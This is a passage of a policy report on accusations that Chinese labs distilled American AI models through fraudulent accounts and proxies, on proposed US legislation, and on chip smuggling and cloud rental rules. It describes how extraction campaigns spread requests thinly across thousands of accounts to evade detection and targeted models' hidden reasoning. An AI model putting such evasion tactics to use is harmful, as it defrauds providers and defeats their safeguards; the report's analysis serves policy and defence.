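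MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent, although OpenAI's memo had focused on DeepSeek. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic could see who sent the questions but not what the labs did with the answers. It inferred the purpose from patterns such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill. That inference is reasonable because few ordinary customers send prompts like that. But the February report contains no logs that an outsider could check, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

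### The White House and Kimi K3

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

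Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

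Moonshot would have had little time to train K3 on Fable's answers. Outsiders had access to Fable for only about 18 days before K3 came out, because Anthropic withdrew it for most of June after the Commerce Department's letter. Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model this large before Fable's release, so it could have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training. It could have used answers from older American models for much longer.

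When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July, he offered a different kind of evidence, saying that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A developer can deliberately watermark its model's text by hiding a statistical pattern in it. Such a pattern would be good evidence if outsiders could test for it. Similarities of style would be weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by American models and any developer may collect it by accident.

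OpenAI reported on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer. It saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity by over 15,000 users, according to ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved worked for one organisation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The requests peaked more than a week after K3's release, so that peak cannot explain K3's scores at launch.

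Anthropic said in its September report that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests on to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary use to anyone checking the accounts one at a time. One of these requests, made to Moonshot's Kimi, was for analysis of surveillance-camera footage and had links to the Chinese military, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

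### Open weights in July

K3 also divided Americans over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Some wanted to ban them from American infrastructure because of security risks and stolen know-how. Opponents of restrictions were largely software developers who used the models. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that were cheaper than American ones. He had a commercial reason to hold this view, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models.

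Unlike those who wanted controls, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, saw K3 as a reason to avoid them. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned against "bureaucratic controls" driven by fear and by companies that hoped to gain from regulation. The administration then took a position between the two sides. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that it defended open models and called legitimate distillation vital to them, but accused Moonshot of theft.

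In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) takes a similar position: he would sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. His distinction is hard to apply to K3. If Moonshot used fraud to build it, an American start-up that downloads the free weights benefits from the fraud without having taken part in it.

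### The September advisory and Beijing's answers

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

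The advisory lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used and 18 that Moonshot allegedly used, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The DeepSeek list includes Grok 4, which xAI released about six months after R1, so the list cannot be a record of how DeepSeek built the original R1. Such a list also shows only which models a company queried. Determining how much the answers improved the company's own models would require its training records.

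According to Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, the agencies thought that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, but they did not say that it had ordered them. Chinese government documents are consistent with that assessment. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and official records, published in The Standard as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that in January eight Chinese agencies had encouraged distillation for industrial use. None of the government documents told companies to distil American models.

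China's Ministry of Commerce gave Beijing's fullest reply after the K3 accusation, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the charges lacked evidence and legal backing, and called them a double standard because, it said, many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and to areas such as front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) where Chinese models were already among the best. It threatened countermeasures if Washington imposed sanctions.

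The ministry's complaint about evidence has some merit, since the public still relies largely on statements by rivals and intelligence agencies. Its point about timing is weaker. A short gap between releases makes it unlikely that a lab built its whole model from the latest American one, but a lab that distils continuously would also release soon after the model it copies. The claim that American firms do the same may well be true, but Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude.

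Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters review, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

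### Anthropic's countermeasures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, reported that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. The defences mainly protect Claude's written-out reasoning, which is worth more to a distiller than the final answer. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, limited usage and charged persistent abusers for blocked requests. It acknowledged that it was turning away significant revenue.

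The figure is an early estimate by Anthropic, which built the defences and can count only the extraction it notices. The remaining extraction could still be useful. If a similar cut had applied to the 16 million exchanges in the February report, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would have got through, and even the lower number is more than DeepSeek's share of the original total.

Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, below 0.1 per cent, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If distillation is rare, even a rate this low could mean that the filter blocks about as many legitimate requests as distillers' requests. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are attempts at distillation and the filter stops 95 per cent of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would block 950 distillers'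 requests and 999 legitimate ones. Toner warned the Senate in April that measures against misuse also catch normal customers and make American products less attractive.

### What a student can learn from answers

If p(y) is the teacher's probability for the next token y and q(y) the student's, training by Google's original method minimises:

loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

An outsider normally sees only the token that the teacher chose, and minimises −log q(y) for that token. Averaged over many samples, this has the same effect as training on the teacher's full probabilities, because the teacher chooses each token y with probability p(y). Outsiders can therefore make up for not seeing the probabilities by collecting more answers, which is one reason they want millions of them.

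A lab can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude as a grader. The grades provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can improve the student more than imitation can because the student may find solutions that the teacher would not have written.

The student model still needs a good foundation. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would provide 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. No lab could build a broad model from so little text. But the later stages of training use far less data, and good examples are very valuable there. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 72.6 per cent of the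 problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and 47 per cent after reinforcement learning instead.

A team can get some benefit from much less. The Reuters review describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a larger Qwen model. A provider is unlikely to notice 5,000 answers in its ordinary traffic, so defences against industrial campaigns will do little about projects this small. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

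A teacher model's answers cover only what someone thought to ask, and they do not show how its developers trained it. The Shanghai researchers themselves cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Toner thought in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. Fedasiuk agrees that distillation helps Chinese labs get started on reasoning, but he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also regards Moonshot's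 work on "swarms" of cooperating agents as the company's own.

Both American positions have implications for chip policy. Anthropic argues that people who are unaware of the distillation wrongly take China's fast progress as proof that chip controls have failed. If Anthropic is right, the controls work better than they seem to. If Chinese labs mostly advance through their own research, stopping distillation will not give the United States the much longer lead that some people expect. Anthropic's explanation also supports the policies the company favours.

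K3 fits neither extreme. It beat Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding, which would be hard to do by imitation alone. A student model can beat its teacher's average if a lab collects several answers to each question and keeps only the best, but someone still has to build the selection process and the base model. On the public evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese labs months of work on particular skills, such as coding and tool use, and was not the main source of their general ability. The official's claim could still be right if classified evidence shows much more distillation than the companies have reported.

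Anthropic's countermeasures offer a rough test of how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. If the countermeasures hold and other American labs match them, a Chinese industry that depends heavily on distillation should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. If Chinese models keep pace, the other explanations for their progress become more likely. The supply of chips will also change, which will make the result harder to interpret.

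### Why distillation is not plainly illegal

Copyright requires a human author, which makes it as hard to claim for a model's answers as for its weights. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Aishwarya Tiwari, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, concludes that the answers a distiller collects have no copyright protection. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another court ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A distiller could cite the ruling on training in its defense if Anthropic sued it for copyright infringement.

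Trade secret law protects only secrets, and a provider gives its model's answers to anyone who pays. *Compulife Software v. Newman* may help providers overcome this problem. The defendants had hired a hacker to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret. It held that using a bot to collect so many quotes could be "improper means" even if no other law forbade it.

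The comparison with a language model is imperfect. The Compulife defendants copied a large part of an existing database, while a distiller collects new answers and never obtains the weights. Federal trade secret law also expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Tiwari adds that Compulife's users had only implied permission to look up quotes, while an AI customer pays for the right to ask questions. That defence is good for a customer in good standing but much weaker for a company that Anthropic refuses to serve and that gets in under a false name.

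Contract law is more direct, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. But those terms bind only the customer, and a lab that buys outputs from a reseller or data broker may never have agreed to them. Even if it had, an American company would struggle to collect damages from a firm in Beijing.

Prosecutors could also try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. But a paying customer has authorisation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that misusing legitimate access does not violate the act. Someone who returns after a ban has a weaker defence. In 2016 an appeals court found that a company had violated the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Ordinary fraud law might also cover the use of fake identities. The Supreme Court held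 in 2025 that lying to obtain a deal can be fraud even if the other side loses nothing, but prosecutors would have to show that a model's answers count as property.

So the law is stronger against the disguised accounts that Anthropic describes than against a customer who distils at great scale without deception. But most of the accused companies' staff are in China, where American prosecutors cannot reach them.

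### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the main House bill, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) protects American-owned closed models. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to build or improve another one, by questioning that does any of the following:

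- gets around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms of service that prohibit training other models on the outputs

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of questions, coordinated accounts and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used nearly the same signs in February. Training that complies with the owner's terms is exempt.

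The bill's countries of concern are China and Russia, and the secretary of state could add other countries that are under an American arms embargo. But its "entities of concern" include any foreign person, anywhere, who attempts a model extraction attack. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms would qualify, but an American one would not. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell such entities disguised access, but not services that only help people in countries of concern reach the internet for free expression.

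| Days after the bill becomes law | Who acts | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | State Department | Identify the attackers and the sellers of disguised access |
| 210 | Commerce Department | Report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years |
| 210 | Commerce Department | Publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks |
| 210 | The committee that manages the Entity List | Vote on whether to add offenders |
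| No deadline | The president | Freeze offenders' property, if he chooses |

The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". As introduced, the bill requires the vote on the Entity List only for organisations identified through monitoring after the 180-day assessment is complete. Read literally, that leaves a 30-day window before the vote is due and excludes anything Moonshot or DeepSeek may have done earlier. However, the president could sanction either company for past conduct, and BIS can already list companies under existing rules.

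The bill's criminal penalties would apply to violating the sanctions, not to distillation itself. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under the emergency-powers law. If the president froze Moonshot's property, an American cloud company that knowingly went on paying Moonshot could face prosecution. A Moonshot employee who then bought access to Claude under a false name could also be prosecuted, because the penalties extend to anyone who causes a violation, and the purchase would cause Anthropic to deal with a sanctioned firm.

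The House committee on China went further in an April report. It urged the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage and recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors would still have to show that someone took a trade secret, which raises the same problem as in *Compulife*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously, but neither chamber had passed it by November.

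### The Senate bill and shared defences

On 5 August, Senators Bill Hagerty, Tim Scott, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a counterpart, the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act. According to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), published by Hagerty's office, the bill would direct the executive branch to identify and expose foreign offenders and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them. Kim, a Democrat, said the aim was to maintain "as large a lead as possible", the same words Sullivan had used for chips in 2022. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which Scott chairs, and was still there in November.

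Both bills would have the government work with AI companies on detection. H.R. 8283 specifies a confidential channel for companies to voluntarily report attacks to the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing such information among themselves by April. Cooperation on detection seems to be the most useful part of the legislation, because a distiller that spreads its questions over several providers may look harmless to each of them.

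A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define a distillation attack and develop voluntary ways to prevent one. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed it in October, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Harrigan fears that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind the United States at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, and will spend heavily once the American boom falters. Whitesides, a Democrat, wants to use the extra months of lead time to build safeguards.

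### Terms of service as national security law

Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but objects, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, that the bill's definition depends on private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. A company could make a foreign customer's ordinary research grounds for federal sanctions just by changing its terms. A doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on Claude's answers could meet the definition without using a false name or posing any danger.

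Maldonado would require both account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities, and would explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. The bill's text does not prevent officials from sanctioning a student, though its defenders can answer that officials would be unlikely to do so. Defenders can also point out that the bill exempts whatever the owner allows, but that leaves the decision to the company. A definition that requires fraud would still cover the February campaigns as Anthropic describes them, so narrowing the bill in this way would have little downside.

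The evidence for the public list is another weak point, because it would probably come from AI companies, which gain when the government names a competitor. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name, with secret sources left out. That would also answer part of Beijing's complaint.

American start-ups could not appear on the list, but they might lose models they rely on. Nearly 200 of them urged the US government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to the Chinese commerce ministry. If the US sanctioned Moonshot, start-ups could probably no longer pay the company for access to K3. It is less clear whether they could keep using free copies, because the emergency-powers law does not let the president block imports of "information or informational materials", and that exception may or may not cover model weights.

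### Companies that trained on other people's work

Authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment, and to many of them the companies' complaints about distillation sound hypocritical. The companies can reply that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from, while a model trained on a novel does not replace the novel. Illustrators and journalists dispute this, saying that AI systems do compete with them. The companies can also reply, more convincingly, that they did not need thousands of false identities to read the web, although Anthropic's collection of pirated books weakens this argument.

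The companies also warn that distilled models acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. Anthropic cites Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which it says drew on the cyber skills of American models. The US government's AI testing centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. This is a serious concern, but the missing safeguards are the choice of the distilled model's developer. A lab that developed the same skills through its own research and published the weights would create the same danger.

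One radical alternative is to legalise distillation outright by barring companies from enforcing contract terms that forbid training on a model's outputs. Others could then train on those outputs, as AI companies claim the right to train on books, and small developers could build cheaper models without fear of a lawsuit. Fraudulent accounts could remain illegal. The objection is that labs would have less reason to spend billions on a model if competitors could copy its abilities at once. They might also hide more of their models' reasoning or refuse to sell their best models.

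Tiwari instead wants Congress to forbid systematic extraction, even through a paid account, with exceptions for research and for testing how models compare. Neither distillation bill covers American companies that copy other American companies, but Tiwari's law would protect the leading American labs from rivals at home as well as abroad. Legalising distillation only within the United States would be hard to combine with a policy of slowing China, because an American start-up could distil Claude and publish the weights, and Moonshot could download them the same day.

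## Smuggled chips and rented computing power up to November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can still buy ones that a middleman has diverted from another country, which breaks American law. It can also rent them in a data centre abroad, which American officials generally treated as legal until November 2026. Smuggled chips keep working in China for years, whatever Washington does next, but rented chips stay in places like Malaysia, where the owner can cut the customer off.

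### How smugglers get chips into China

Large-scale smuggling usually starts with an ordinary-looking order. A company in Southeast Asia buys servers for a data centre it claims to run, then hands them to brokers who ship them to China. In the largest American case so far, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to such a company. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment alleges that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went on to China, with $510 million worth arriving in April and May 2025 alone.

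Inspections do not always detect smuggling. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, hiding that the real ones had gone to China.

These chips are sold fairly openly in China because selling them there is legal. In 2024, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. Dealers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The Financial Times reported that by mid-2025 the most widely available of these chips was the B200, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China.

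### How many chips they have moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure blends two estimates, one of which starts from the cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public:

| Case | Chips | H100 equivalents | Basis |
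| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Gap between imports and the chips Nvidia catalogued |
| Two cases in Singapore | About 15,600 | About 15,600 | Fraud charges |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | US plea deal |
| Seven smaller cases | About 11,000 | About 11,000 | Charges or press reports |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of the total. Most of the allegations had not gone through a court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, so Epoch AI first discounts the cases and then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

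A rough version of the calculation includes three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, for a total of about 190,000 H100 equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for false or exaggerated reports leaves about 150,000. If journalists and investigators notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as high, or 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000. Across Epoch AI's range of detection rates, the rough total runs from 190,000 at 80 per cent to 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, and Epoch AI based its central value partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

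The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed between 20 and 200 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips. The result is about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an even wider range.

The think tank CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year, but it borrowed much of the CNAS method for its dealer estimate, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

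Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is large and involves only one country. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents, though the figure of 660,000 is much less certain.

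### Renting chips abroad

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that the 2023 licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But a Malaysian company could import the same chips without a licence and rent them to Alibaba, because BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

Chinese companies rented a lot of computing power abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They can also rent in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their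 latest models on Blackwell chips. If so, they must have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

The amount of computing power China rents is even harder to estimate than the number of chips smuggled, because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) sets a lower limit of 670,000 H100 equivalents, based on deals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, King takes the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American AI labs use. This leaves about 9 million, but that figure covers the capacity available to every customer in the world, so it is too high to be much help as a limit. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower limit. A simulation by ChinaTalk gave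 about 1 million.

The Institute for Progress expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The 2026 forecast fits the other estimates reasonably well. Epoch AI's numbers imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, plus 660,000 from smuggling. If it also rented 670,000, renting supplied 26 per cent of the total. The 2027 forecast depends on how the November rule affects renting.

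### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American investigators suspect it also diverted chips to China.

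The main public evidence is a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not checked. For the low end of its range, Epoch AI assumes that none of them reached China.

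Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the Commerce and Justice departments' joint statement on the case from November 2026. American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but it has not charged Megaspeed.

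The case became a scandal in the second week of November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and that American officials suspected her of spying for China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. Reuters could not verify the spying claim, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026). China calls it groundless, and no court has ruled on it. Megaspeed says that it obeys American export law and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips.

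The scandal also exposed a quarrel within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the trade representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen", as Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports. Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to worsen relations with China. That explanation is plausible, because Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Democrats in Congress are looking into another possibility, that Nvidia influenced Commerce's investigation.

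Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, the day Huang returned to Nvidia. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was an Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed company, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The listing means officials found that the companies act against American interests, but it does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

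Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already applies American law to advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters only for weaker ones. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

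### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, a week before the blacklisting, BIS released a rule against both smuggling chips and renting computing power, which took effect three days later. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an agency presenting its own regulation.

To combat smuggling, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments to BIS every month. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also require a licence, unless the US government has already approved the recipient.

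To limit renting, the rule requires a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. That is low for a commercial data centre, but 758 H100s could still repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months. Training Grok 4 on them would take more than 50 years.

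The exemption for American companies does not apply to this second control, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Microsoft can ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it plans to rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance.

Data centres and their suppliers have several new duties:

- The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.
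- The checks extend to the customer's customers. A Singapore start-up that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as Chinese demand.
- A data centre that imported its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. It cannot avoid this by splitting the work between linked sites.
- A data centre that already serves Chinese companies on this scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if it wants to continue.

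BIS will decide applications under both controls case by case. It exempted systems that only rank or recommend products and content, so a data centre in Singapore can keep running the system that recommends videos on a Chinese app if the supplier reports the arrangement.

The rule also formally rescinds Biden's Diffusion Framework, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That removes 4E091, the unenforced export control on closed model weights, so prosecutors could not use it against future weight thieves.

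### Gaps and legal doubts

The most obvious gap is in the United States itself. The rule covers exports, so it does not limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent from chips in Virginia. American officials can watch such a customer more easily, which may be why they tolerate it, but the company gets the same computing power as it would abroad.

BIS may also lack the authority to regulate renting. It had long held that it had no such authority, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, the cloud-computing bill that passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS can reply that the rule regulates the chips and what their owners do with them, which is closer to its existing powers. A data centre that loses a large customer has good reason to sue, but the Export Control Reform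 Act shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over its rules.

BIS also claims that some renting has been illegal since 2023. The older rule forbids unlicensed exports "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says this always included exports to data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Few companies could have guessed this interpretation from the text, and a company that reports itself admits to a violation that a court might not recognise.

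Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS doesn't clearly say whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to the total a data centre rents to all of them. If it applies separately, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same operator without a licence. The firm also notes that the February deadline applies to data centres providing a "significant volume" of compute, a phrase BIS does not define.

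BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS may add more countries and has threatened import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion. Trump has also talked about limiting the data centres that American companies run abroad, but he had not done so by late November.

### Prosecutions and fines

Until licences and customer checks take effect, prosecution is the main deterrent to smugglers. The clearest American success is the case against Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty with its owner in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and the owner faced up to ten years in prison. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump approved the sale of H200s to China. Unlicensed exports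 remained illegal after the approval, but defence lawyers can now argue that they did little harm.

Epoch AI counts 1,776 Hao Global chips that reached China, about 0.3 per cent of its median estimate for all smuggling. If prosecutors prove the whole allegation in the Supermicro case, that case will account for about a fifth of the estimate. Even then, they will have proved a case against the sellers but not the Chinese buyers.

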